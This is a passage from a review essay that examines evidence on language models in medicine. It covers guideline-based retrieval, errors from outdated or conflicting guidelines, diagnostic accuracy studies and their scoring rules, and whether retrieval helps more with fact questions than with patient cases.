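A meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright (2025), which Vollmer and colleagues cite, compared language models with and without retrieval on biomedical tasks. On average, retrieval multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 1.35, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.53.

For a model that is right 70% of the time, the calculation is:

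$$\frac{0.70}{0.30}\times 1.35=3.15,\qquad \frac{3.15}{1+3.15}\approx 0.76$$

Accuracy therefore rises from 70% to about 76%, which removes roughly a fifth of the errors. The confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of 74% to 78%. For a model that starts at 95%, the same odds ratio raises accuracy to only about 96%.

This average is a poor predictor of how much a current model would gain from a particular guideline, because the pooled studies were published in 2023 and 2024, tested models that are now old, and covered a range of tasks. The gain can be much larger when a document contains the answers and the model learned little of its content in training. For GPT-4o mini on the German stroke and carotid guidelines, the odds ratio works out to about 5.4.

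*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies, concludes in its abstract that retrieval improved usability but not accuracy. However, only one of the studies used retrieval, and the review reports only usability results for it. In that study, 20 caregivers gave a GPT-4-based system with retrieval an average usability score of 83.8, compared with 72.5 for ChatGPT-3.5 without retrieval.

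The finding that accuracy did not improve comes from a different study in the review, which tested changes to ChatGPT's instructions, so the review is not evidence that retrieval fails to improve accuracy. The usability gain may also be partly due to the stronger model.

### Errors particular to guidelines

Parts of a guideline can become outdated while the rest stays current. For instance, NICE's thyroid guideline includes a recommendation, dated 2023, that doctors ask patients about biotin, a supplement that can distort thyroid tests. An older copy could look almost identical but lack this advice. If a collection contains both versions, a search based on similarity does not account for which is newer.

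None of the guideline studies above measured how often systems give outdated advice. Their tests could not easily detect such advice, because the reference answers generally came from the same copy of the guideline that the system searched. Vollmer and colleagues, for example, used a guideline from March 2021 in tests that continued until July 2026. If a recommendation had changed by then, a system that repeated the old one would still have been marked correct. Developers can reduce the risk of outdated advice by promptly replacing old versions of guidelines.

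Current guidelines from different countries can also disagree. European and American guidelines differ on which men should have PSA screening and how often. Tung and colleagues had their system answer from each guideline separately and then combine the results. Where the recommended intervals differed, the system gave both, whereas the junior doctors generally followed one guideline. Users can see the disagreement, but they still have to choose. The researchers accepted an answer that agreed with either guideline, so the 95.5% score does not show whether the advice suited local practice.

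Conventional RAG does not keep different guidelines separate. It could retrieve a European passage and an American one for the same question, and the model might combine them into a testing schedule that neither guideline recommends.

Even guidelines from the right country may not be specific enough for antibiotics, because the common bacteria and their drug resistance vary from place to place. In *An antibiotic chatbot*, Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues therefore restricted their system to the local guidelines of Oxford University Hospitals.

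Tables also cause errors. Vach and colleagues found that some searches failed because tables were unreadable. The NICE team converted its files into a format that preserves tables and lists, but layout still caused a mistake. In the thyroid guideline, an instruction about an extra hormone test applies to some adults as well as to children, but it comes directly after a bullet point about children. The model that scored faithfulness interpreted the instruction as applying only to children and marked down a correct answer. A model writing the answer could make the same mistake.

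Flowcharts are probably harder still, because text extraction may keep the words in the boxes but lose the arrows that show which step comes next. The studies did not score flowcharts separately, so the size of this problem is unknown.

Splitting the text can also separate a recommendation from its conditions. NICE advises doctors to consider dissolving certain large leg-vein clots through a catheter, but only if the patient has had symptoms for less than 14 days and meets other conditions, including a low risk of bleeding. If a passage ended before that list, the treatment would seem suitable for someone with a month of symptoms. The NICE team reduced this risk by splitting at headings and letting the pieces of long sections overlap. In the German study, some searches failed because information was scattered across fragments.

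A system can leave out an exception even when it has the whole passage. Most of the unsafe answers in the NICE test were incomplete, for example by omitting some of the criteria for cancer screening. The automated faithfulness score did not detect these omissions because it does not measure completeness. o4-mini had the highest faithfulness score, at 99.5%, yet the clinicians considered three times as many of its answers unsafe as GPT-4.1's.

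Finally, a guideline may not cover the patient's situation. Someone with heart failure, kidney disease and a new cancer may need advice from three guidelines, and perhaps none of them addresses the combination. The NICE test did not examine such cases. A general rule can also fit a patient badly, as it did for the 72-year-old whom the PSA system ruled out for screening. Such judgements remain difficult even when the system has the guideline text. In the first round of the oral cancer study, GPT-5 with the guideline averaged 4.46 on easy questions and 3.54 on hard ones.

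### When the guideline has no answer

When a guideline doesn't cover a question, the safest response is usually to tell the user so. Developers can instruct the model to do this. The NICE system's instructions, for example, include a fixed reply for when the retrieved text contains nothing relevant, but Lewis and colleagues did not test whether the system used it when it should. A high score on questions the guidelines do answer doesn't show whether the system responds correctly to those they don't.

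In *RAG-X*, Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026) looked more directly at what happens when a search misses the answer. One of their tests had 59 questions about 11 US guidelines on preventive care, such as screening. Retrieval raised accuracy from 35% to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 33% to 69% for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 50% to 54% for Qwen2.5 7B.

The researchers then checked whether the retrieved passages contained the answer and whether the model's response appeared to follow them. They classed 33.9% of responses as "lucky guesses", in which the search had missed the answer but the model responded as though it had support. Such a response may be correct if the model learned the fact in training, but others produced the same way may be wrong.

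That figure is uncertain. The software checked whether a passage contained the answer by comparing its wording and meaning with a reference answer, so it may have missed some valid support. The models were also small, and a current frontier model might detect a failed search more often. But the result fits Kousar and colleagues' finding that giving models the correct dosing rules for painkillers made most of them worse at detecting when a question lacked necessary information.

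Another option is to stop the model from writing its own answer. Lewis and colleagues describe a chatbot at University College London Hospital that displays only text copied word for word from the hospital's guidelines. The chatbot found all the critical information in a test on six short documents. This design prevents the model from inventing a recommendation, but the chatbot could still show a genuine one that does not apply to the patient.

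## How well do AI models diagnose from symptoms?

Given a well-documented case, strong language models now often name the right condition more reliably than doctors tested on the same text. They are weaker at listing every condition worth considering, and some lose accuracy when they have to gather the information themselves. Published error rates range from about 1% to more than 80%, and much of the variation comes from how researchers choose cases and score answers. Most of these studies tested the models without retrieval.

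### A failure rate above 80%

The least favorable headline result comes from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), a study in *JAMA Network Open*. The researchers gave 21 models 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a reference work for health professionals. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and ranged from older ones such as Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers turned web search off and did not enable optional reasoning settings, which let a model work through a problem at length before it answers.

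The models received each vignette in stages. They first got basics such as the patient's age, sex and symptoms, and had to pick out the possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis). They then got examination findings and laboratory results, along with questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment, even if their differential diagnosis was wrong. Each model went through every vignette three times, producing 16,254 responses in total.

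*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Mass General Brigham's announcement of its study, reports that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had the full information, but all of them failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The paper makes a weaker claim, that failure rates for differential diagnosis "often" exceeded 80%.

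The questions required models to select every option that applied, and the researchers counted any answer that was not fully correct as a failure. A model failed if it picked only five of six correct conditions, or if it picked all six and added an incorrect seventh.

Strict scoring can produce a figure like this almost unaided. Suppose a question offers eight conditions, and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole question right is:

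$$0.8^8\approx 0.17$$

The model would fail 83% of such questions even with four out of five individual judgements right. Questions with a single correct answer don't carry this penalty, which helps explain why final diagnosis looks so much better.

Raw accuracy, however, averaged between 81% and 90% across all types of question for every model. Differential diagnosis was still the weakest area, about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis in the researchers' regression. If final diagnosis was above 90%, raw accuracy on the differential was very roughly 70% to 80%. A gap that small is possible only if raw accuracy gives credit for partly correct answers. The study shows that models are weaker at differential diagnosis, but not that they get it badly wrong four times out of five.

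The study's summary score, PrIME-LLM, gives models lower numbers than plain accuracy does because it is based on area. The study plots a model's accuracy on five kinds of task as a pentagon, then divides the pentagon's area by the largest possible area. A model that scored 88% on all five would get 0.88², or 0.77. Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.78, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 0.64.

The models' failure rate cannot establish Rao and colleagues' conclusion that models settle too early on a single answer where a doctor would keep several possibilities open, because it counts lists that are too long as well as lists that are too short. No doctors answered the questions, so there is also no human failure rate for comparison. The MSD Manual's cases are public, and the models may have seen them in training, which would make the scores too high.

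A graded scale avoids some of these problems. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewers assessed a language model's advice to clinicians in African primary care. They rated its handling of the differential diagnosis as strong in 83% of responses and partial or incomplete in 15%. Another 1.6% had major gaps or misleading information. An all-or-nothing rule would have counted 17% of the responses as failures. The major gaps were serious, though. One response left out a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen.

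### Difficult published cases

Writing a list of possible diagnoses is harder than choosing from given options, but the scoring is usually more lenient. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September 2024, on 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). These are difficult real cases published for teaching. The model answered without searching.

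The model put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of 143 cases and included it somewhere in its list in 78.3%. The researchers also counted lists that contained a very close or potentially helpful suggestion, which raised the total to 97.9%. The error rate is therefore 48%, 22% or 2%, depending on which answers count as correct.

The most lenient figure is hard to interpret because a close answer may still be the wrong disease. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an earlier test of GPT-4 on an NEJM case. The patient had a heart attack associated with pregnancy, probably from a tear in a coronary artery. GPT-4's suggestions included peripartum cardiomyopathy, a different heart complication of pregnancy in which the heart muscle weakens around the time of birth. Graders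 also disagree about such answers. In one earlier study of NEJM cases, two scorers gave the same score only 66% of the time.

Models may also have memorized published cases during training. o1-preview's accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of its success therefore does not seem to come from having read the answers.

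The evidence is less impressive for dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss. On a set of teaching cases, o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses at triage included a median of 92% of these conditions, which was not significantly better than the results for GPT-4, senior doctors or doctors in training. The comparison covered only 18 cases, too few to rule out a modest advantage, but it provides no evidence that the model is safer than doctors at catching these conditions.

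### Emergency and urgent-care patients

The *Science* study also used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 and two senior physicians each wrote a differential diagnosis at three points in each patient's stay, using only the text available at the time. Two other physicians scored the lists and could almost never tell which ones o1 had written. The table shows how often the lists from o1 and each senior physician contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

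| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, this means that o1 found the diagnosis in 51 patients and the physicians in 42 and 38. The model's lead was largest when there was least information, which fits poorly with the claim that models only cope with complete cases. It also shows how much information matters, since o1 missed a third of the diagnoses at triage and fewer than a fifth by admission. (The 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gives slightly lower figures for 79 patients. The published version dropped "superhuman" from the title.)

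This comparison measures skill at reading a record, because the physicians could not see or examine anyone. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out that the task was to offer a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that nobody analysed which patients the model got wrong. In an interview with Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, says models are very good at combining information that a physician has curated, or at collecting it from a patient in words, but poor at the rest of the diagnostic process, such as examining the patient and making further enquiries.

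*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE system, which interviewed patients itself. A prospective study follows patients forward instead of reusing old records. In this one, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first half of the study and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest. There is no mention of search in the description of the system.

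Eight weeks later, reviewers read the charts of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and determined a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or one very close to it, first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75%, and in its top seven in 90%. Clinicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's lists about as highly as those of the doctors and nurse practitioners who saw the patients, but judged the humans' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective.

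This study is the closest of these to ordinary care, but the clinicians' diagnoses were not independent of AMIE's, because they received its transcript and list of possible diagnoses before the visit. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on clinical judgement without a confirming test, so AMIE may sometimes have influenced the diagnosis that reviewers later used to grade it. Its accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, in the 46 cases that a test confirmed. Staff also screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one.

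An earlier version of AMIE, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and could search, helped doctors with a much narrower set of patients. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial in which nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. One cardiologist assessed each record with AMIE and another assessed it without. Heart specialists who did not know which assessments had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively.

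The trial is good evidence that AMIE improves a cardiologist's written assessment, but weak evidence that it improves diagnosis. The specialists preferred the assisted assessments on management and further testing, but rated assisted and unassisted assessments equal on diagnosis. They noted missing or incorrect diagnoses about as often in both. The trial cannot show what search contributed, because no cardiologist used a version of AMIE without it. In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant, although AMIE often corrected itself when they challenged it.

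### When the model has to ask

Written cases include the findings that someone else thought to look for. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) removed that help by turning 304 NEJM cases into step-by-step exercises. The model started with two or three sentences about the patient and could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model held the case file and revealed only what the first one requested, inventing plausible results for any test not in the file.

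OpenAI's o3 reached the right diagnosis in 78.6% of cases and the older GPT-4o in 49.3%. An answer counted as right if it would have led to largely the same treatment as the correct diagnosis. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, also built MAI-DxO, in which one model plays five doctors with different jobs. For instance, one keeps a ranked list of hypotheses and another looks for evidence against the top one. The most accurate version, which used o3, scored 85.5%.

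The extra structure helped in one case, where a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated. o3 alone focused on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO's reasoning covered poisons available inside a hospital, and its question about hand sanitizer revealed that the patient had swallowed some. A blood test confirmed it.

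In the same study, 21 physicians averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent cases, but this is not a fair estimate of how doctors perform at work. All were generalists, while the cases came from every specialty and were chosen by the journal for their difficulty. The researchers also barred the physicians from using search engines and other outside resources, because the answers are online. The models had no search tool in this test either, but they had been trained on far more specialist literature than any generalist could read. The physicians ordered an average of $2,963 worth of care per case and o3 ordered $7,850, although one version of MAI-DxO scored 79.9% for about $2,400.

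Newer models do well on less unusual cases. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians. Each model questioned a simulated patient and used software tools to consult records and order tests. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly, and GPT-6 Astra 87.4%.

However, the best model passed only 29.4% of cases when it also had to ask every required question and take every required action, such as ordering a test. All-or-nothing scoring explains this gap, as it does part of the *JAMA Network Open* result. The median case required four questions and five actions, and missing any one of them meant failure. Claude Opus 5 raised 89.9% of the required topics, but completed all the required actions in only 44.1% of cases. Some omissions may reflect one clinician's preferences. Others would matter to a patient, because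 even a correct diagnosis is partly a guess without the test to confirm it.

In the same study, the effect of having to interview the patient varied by model. GPT-5.4 was 12.9 percentage points more accurate when it interviewed the patient than when it received a completed intake form, while DeepSeek-v4-pro was 34.5 points less accurate. The form contained the patient's history but apparently no test results, so access to tests may account for some of GPT-5.4's gain. DeepSeek-v4-pro did worse even though the interview gave it access to more information than the form did.

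On harder cases, even the best model misses the diagnosis nearly half the time when it has to question the patient. *Hx2Dx* (2026) had seven models question a simulated patient in 1,000 NEJM cases. The most accurate, GLM 5.3 Flash, gave a correct or partly correct diagnosis in 54.4% of cases, and the least accurate scored 32.5 points lower.

More information can lead a model away from the right answer. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) presented 20 cases in successive rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed 12 correctly after the first round and 16 after the third. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which completed 19 of the cases, fell from 10 correct diagnoses to 4. The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but Gemini's decline suggests that some models discard a good hypothesis too readily.

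How an AI interviews the user also affects how well it diagnoses. In *SymptomAI* (2026), a randomized study of 13,917 Fitbit app users, AI agents that conducted a dedicated symptom interview before offering a diagnosis did substantially better than agents that let the user lead the conversation.

### Common conditions and rare diseases

The highest scores come from tests on common conditions. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (Xia, 2026) used 400 real outpatient and emergency cases from a Shanghai hospital, covering 35 common conditions in seven specialties. The models received each patient's sex, age band, main complaint, recent history, visit type and hospital department, but no examination findings or test results. The method included no search step. With the cases in Chinese, GPT-6.2 Astra's first diagnosis was correct between 97.9% and 99.1% of the time. Claude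 Fable 5.2 scored between 97.5% and 98.2%, and Gemini 4 Carbon between 96.7% and 97.8%.

The ranges cover six wordings of the same facts, including those of an anxious patient, a less educated patient and a patient who used dialect. No wording changed a frontier model's accuracy by as much as three percentage points. Model size and quality mattered far more, with the small Gemma 3 4B scoring only about 65%.

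Error rates in an ordinary clinic would probably be higher than 1% to 3%. Xia included only complete records with a definite diagnosis, which excludes patients whose symptoms nobody could explain. The department is also a strong hint, because knowing that a patient is in cardiology rules out most of the 35 conditions before any symptoms are considered. Even so, the result is good evidence that current models can diagnose common illnesses from a written history.

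Models have scored much lower on rare diseases. Reese and colleagues tested seven models on 5,213 published cases of 378 genetic diseases and compared them with Exomiser, an established program that matches a patient's findings to the recorded features of each disease. The best language model was again o1-preview.

| Correct diagnosis | o1-preview | Exomiser |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 23.6% | 35.5% |
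| In the top three | 31.2% | 46.3% |
| In the top ten | 36.8% | 58.5% |

The same model put the right diagnosis first in 52% of the NEJM cases, so the difference comes from the test. The diseases are rarer, and the input was unlike a normal case description. Software turned each patient into a template listing an average of 16 standardized terms for findings that were present or absent, which is the format Exomiser was designed for. A program also marked the answers by matching each one to an entry in a catalogue of diseases. It accepted a general name for a disease in place of the exact genetic subtype, but gave no credit for a merely helpful suggestion.

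Exomiser's developers were among the researchers, and the choice of format favoured their program. But the researchers left out genetic data, which greatly improves Exomiser's results. The comparison is fair evidence that a specialized program beat the general models of 2024 and early 2025 at this task. Of the seven models tested, o1-preview did best, ahead of o1-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and three medical models. None of the seven used search. There is no comparable result here for the frontier models of late 2026, which may well have narrowed or closed the gap.

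Researchers can also make models look bad by keeping only the cases they do poorly on. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) gave GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five difficult scenarios without search. The models met only 32% to 42% of the criteria that clinicians had marked as critical. But the test included only scenarios on which the three models averaged less than 60%, so low scores were guaranteed. The scenarios still show what models can miss. In one, all three kept the admission diagnosis of heart failure, although a later blood test was evidence against continuing fluid overload.

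Almost none of this work measures how often a model finds disease in someone who has nothing seriously wrong. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their 304 cases included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not calculate a false-alarm rate. Xia required a definite diagnosis, which leaves much the same gap for common conditions.

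## Does retrieval help equally with facts and with cases?

Conventional retrieval finds much less of the needed information for patient cases than for ordinary health questions. But the strength of the model seems to be a better predictor of how much retrieval helps than the type of question.

The error rates for drugs, guidelines and diagnosis can't show whether retrieval helps equally with facts and with cases, because most of the drug and guideline results come from systems with retrieval and most of the diagnostic results come from models without it. A direct test has to give the same model both kinds of question, with and without retrieval.

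### One search system, two sets of questions

Kim and colleagues come closest to such a test. They used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online consultation platform and 100 multiple-choice vignettes written for students preparing for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered all 200 questions with and without retrieval, which produced 800 responses. The retrieval was conventional RAG, with 16 passages per question drawn from 23.9 million PubMed articles, Wikipedia, 18 textbooks, the medical reference StatPearls and a large set of guidelines.

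Eighteen medical experts then made 80,482 judgements. Nine medical students compared the passages and citations with the list of must-have facts for each question. Nine doctors in specialist training judged whether the responses were true and complete, without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

| Average result of the search | Patient questions | Exam vignettes |
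|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages that were relevant (precision) | 28.1% | 15.5% |
| Needed facts found in the passages (coverage) | 53.6% | 27.8% |
| Questions with no relevant passage at all | 25% | 37% |

On average, about 4.5 of the 16 passages were useful for a patient question and 2.5 for a vignette. The difference in coverage matters more, because a model given only a quarter of the necessary facts has to supply the rest from its training.

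These results fit the idea that retrieval helps more with facts than with cases, but the two question sets do not separate facts from cases cleanly. Patients on a consultation platform ask about doses and waiting times, but they also ask what is wrong with them. Some exam vignettes ask how to manage a condition rather than what it is.

The experts also checked the two sets against lists of must-have facts that were made differently. Doctors had marked the facts for the patient questions. For the vignettes, GPT-4o extracted them from the published answer explanations, and a medical student who checked 293 of its decisions agreed with 80.9%. Explanations of exam answers often cover why the other options are wrong, so the vignette lists may have required more. This could explain some of the gap in coverage, but probably not all of it.

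The search was unreliable for patients too. For a quarter of their questions, it found nothing relevant in a collection of tens of millions of documents.

### How poor passages affect the answer

Retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o's responses with no false statements from 68% to 62%. Across the two models, it also lowered the share of must-have facts in the responses by up to 5.3 percentage points. The experts agreed only moderately about what was true, but each judged all four responses to the same question, so a strict expert would have marked down all four.

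Some of the clearest errors came in answers to questions that look like fact lookups. GPT-4o made an unsupported claim about ibuprofen, and Llama 3.1 8B used passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy in its answer about the plant.

Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. Across all 200 questions, the retrieved passages contained 40.7% of the needed facts, but the passages GPT-4o cited contained only 30.6%, and those Llama cited 22.1%. Statements that cited an irrelevant passage were less likely to be true. When the search missed a needed fact, responses tended to omit it too. Sometimes the same model had included that fact without retrieval, so loosely related text can apparently lead a model to leave out facts it would otherwise include.

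Hard questions may cause part of this pattern by producing both bad searches and bad answers. They can't explain the drop in GPT-4o's factuality, though, because the questions were the same with and without retrieval.

### Retrieval on exam banks and real cases

Kim and colleagues next tested the models on material they had not used in the first experiment. It included 2,374 questions from five medical question banks and 1,278 Clinical Challenges from the JAMA journals. Each challenge describes a patient and offers four options for the diagnosis or the next step. The material also included 2,019 dermatology consultations from hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. For these, the models had to write a ranked list of diagnoses from the text of the notes, without photographs or answer options.

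The table shows accuracy on the question banks, with the weakest model first. The improved retrieval, described below, rewrites the search and filters the results.

| Model | Alone | Change with conventional RAG | Change with improved RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | +2.1 points | +6.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
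| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 |

Conventional RAG made six of the nine models less accurate. GPT-5.4, the strongest, lost 2.6 percentage points on the question banks and 5.0 on the JAMA cases (from 85.4% to 80.4%). It made about a third more mistakes on those cases with RAG than without it.

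On the dermatology records, Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval put a documented diagnosis first in 44.2% of cases. Conventional RAG raised this by 8.2 points, about four times its average gain on the question banks. A plain search therefore clearly helped this model with open-ended diagnosis, the task on which retrieval is supposed to be weakest. The larger Llama 3.1 70B showed no clear change.

The records came from one specialty in one health system, and a language model matched the suggested diagnoses to the documented ones. Privacy rules kept the records on the hospital's computers, so GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were not tested on them. A strong model might have gained nothing from retrieval, as happened on the JAMA cases.

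### Why stronger models gain less

Other comparisons show the same tendency. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 449 cardiology exam questions. Every model improved when given passages from 123 guideline and textbook documents. Llama 3.1 8B gained most, rising by 32.6 points to 57.5%. DeepSeek R1, which scored highest without retrieval, gained only about 1.2 points and reached 88.1%.

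Llama's gain overstates how much retrieval helped it with cardiology. Without retrieval, the model tended to choose option A and scored about 25%. Retrieval corrected this bias, which accounts for some of the improvement. Models that started lower also did not always gain more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose 9.4 points, from 76.6% to 86.0%, while Mistral Large 2, which started lower, gained only 4.3.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026) reports that, among six models tested, retrieval helped the weaker ones more. GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 improved significantly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini did not.

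The most likely explanation is that strong models have already learned most of what textbooks and research abstracts contain, so relevant passages add little, while irrelevant ones can still mislead. Public exam questions rarely cover material a model could not have learned, such as a new drug label or a hospital's own protocol, which is where retrieval should help most. A specialized document can still help a capable model, as the German oral cancer guideline did for GPT-5.

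Weak models do not always benefit from retrieval either, because they also have to interpret the passages. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested two versions of Google's Gemma with only 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Textbook passages did not significantly improve either version's score on US medical licensing-style questions, but the version trained on medical material scored 6.8 points higher than the general one.

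Choosing a better model may therefore matter more than adding retrieval. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) reached that conclusion in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* after testing five openly available models on ten sets of questions. They tried four search methods and four document collections, and the best combination usually scored within one or two points of using no retrieval. They tested none of the strongest commercial models.

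### Searching with the model's first answer

Kim and colleagues tried to fix conventional RAG with two established methods. In one of them, query reformulation, the model first answers the question without searching. The software then uses that answer and its reasoning as the search text. If the user has described only a fever and a rash, the new search text will probably contain disease names.

The second addition is an evidence filter, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers trained on 3,200 of the experts' judgements. It classifies each of the top 256 passages as containing supporting evidence or not. The main model receives up to 32 of the passages that do. If there are none, it answers without any passages.

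On the question banks, the improved system beat conventional RAG for all nine models, and it beat the same model without retrieval for all except Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5.4. On the JAMA cases, it added 5.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.5 for Llama 3.1 70B and 2.0 for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 scored 1.0 point lower than it did without retrieval, so the improvements mostly undid the harm conventional RAG had caused.

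With the improved system, the share of dermatology records for which the model ranked a documented diagnosis first rose by 10.5 percentage points for the small Llama and 5.3 for the large one. Llama 3.1 8B's score on the question banks rose from 53.9% to 57.8% with the filter alone, 58.7% with reformulation alone and 60.5% with both.

The search improved less than these scores might suggest. Experts examined the top eight passages for 27 JAMA cases and found that precision rose from 41.7% with conventional RAG to 53.7% with the improved search, and coverage from 33.6% to 41.1%. But the improved search found nothing relevant for six of the 27 cases, compared with five for conventional RAG. More than a third of the passages the model cited were still irrelevant.

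When a model bases its search on its first answer, the search can make a wrong answer look better supported. In one of the failures, a child had ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, but the model's initial reasoning favoured parvovirus B19, a common childhood virus. The search therefore focused on parvovirus and returned no evidence for ehrlichiosis.

Dermatologists also reviewed the small Llama's lists of diagnoses for 40 of the Yale patients, without knowing which system had produced each list. The top three included an appropriate diagnosis in 72.5% of cases without retrieval, 75.0% with conventional RAG and 85.0% with the improved system. With only 40 cases, these differences could be due to chance.

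Under every approach, the list omitted a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of the 40 cases (15%). If some of the 40 patients had no such diagnosis, the miss rate among those who did was higher. The extra searching and filtering showed no visible safety benefit, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest one.

### The split by question type

To see whether the kind of question mattered, Kim and colleagues sorted the new material into five types. Three came from the question banks: basic biomedical knowledge, clinical knowledge, and clinical decisions that take several steps of reasoning. The JAMA cases and the dermatology records were the other two.

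This breakdown does not show a clean split between facts and cases, because the types on which retrieval helped Llama 3.1 8B most and least both consist of complex patient cases. Conventional RAG lowered the model's score by 0.3 points on the JAMA cases and raised it by 8.2 on the dermatology records. The improved system helped both Llama models on all five types, and the 8B model again gained least on the JAMA cases and most in dermatology.

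Two studies tested the same two Llama models on the same two question banks and got opposite results. MedQA consists of patient vignettes, while MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams, consists mostly of short questions. Kim and colleagues found that conventional RAG raised accuracy on the short questions and lowered it on the vignettes, which seems to support the division between facts and cases. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found the opposite. The table gives their figures for a search of PubMed abstracts.

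| Study and model | Short questions: alone | With retrieval | Vignettes: alone | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 62.0% | 67.2% | 63.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | 67.8% | 70.4% | 79.6% | 77.2% |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.8% | 75.9% | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0% | 79.8% | 89.1% | 90.8% |

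Without retrieval, the same small model got 52.8% of the short questions right in one study and 80.8% in the other. The teams drew different samples from the question bank, but that can't explain a gap of 28 points. Something in how they ran or scored the test evidently affected the scores more than retrieval did, so neither study's pattern is firm evidence about whether retrieval helps equally with facts and cases.

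In Kim and colleagues' study, the improved system, which reformulates queries, turned the small Llama's loss of 3.6 points on vignettes into a gain of 6.8. Conventional RAG's trouble with vignettes therefore seems to come at least partly from using the whole case as the search text, rather than from a lack of useful documents.

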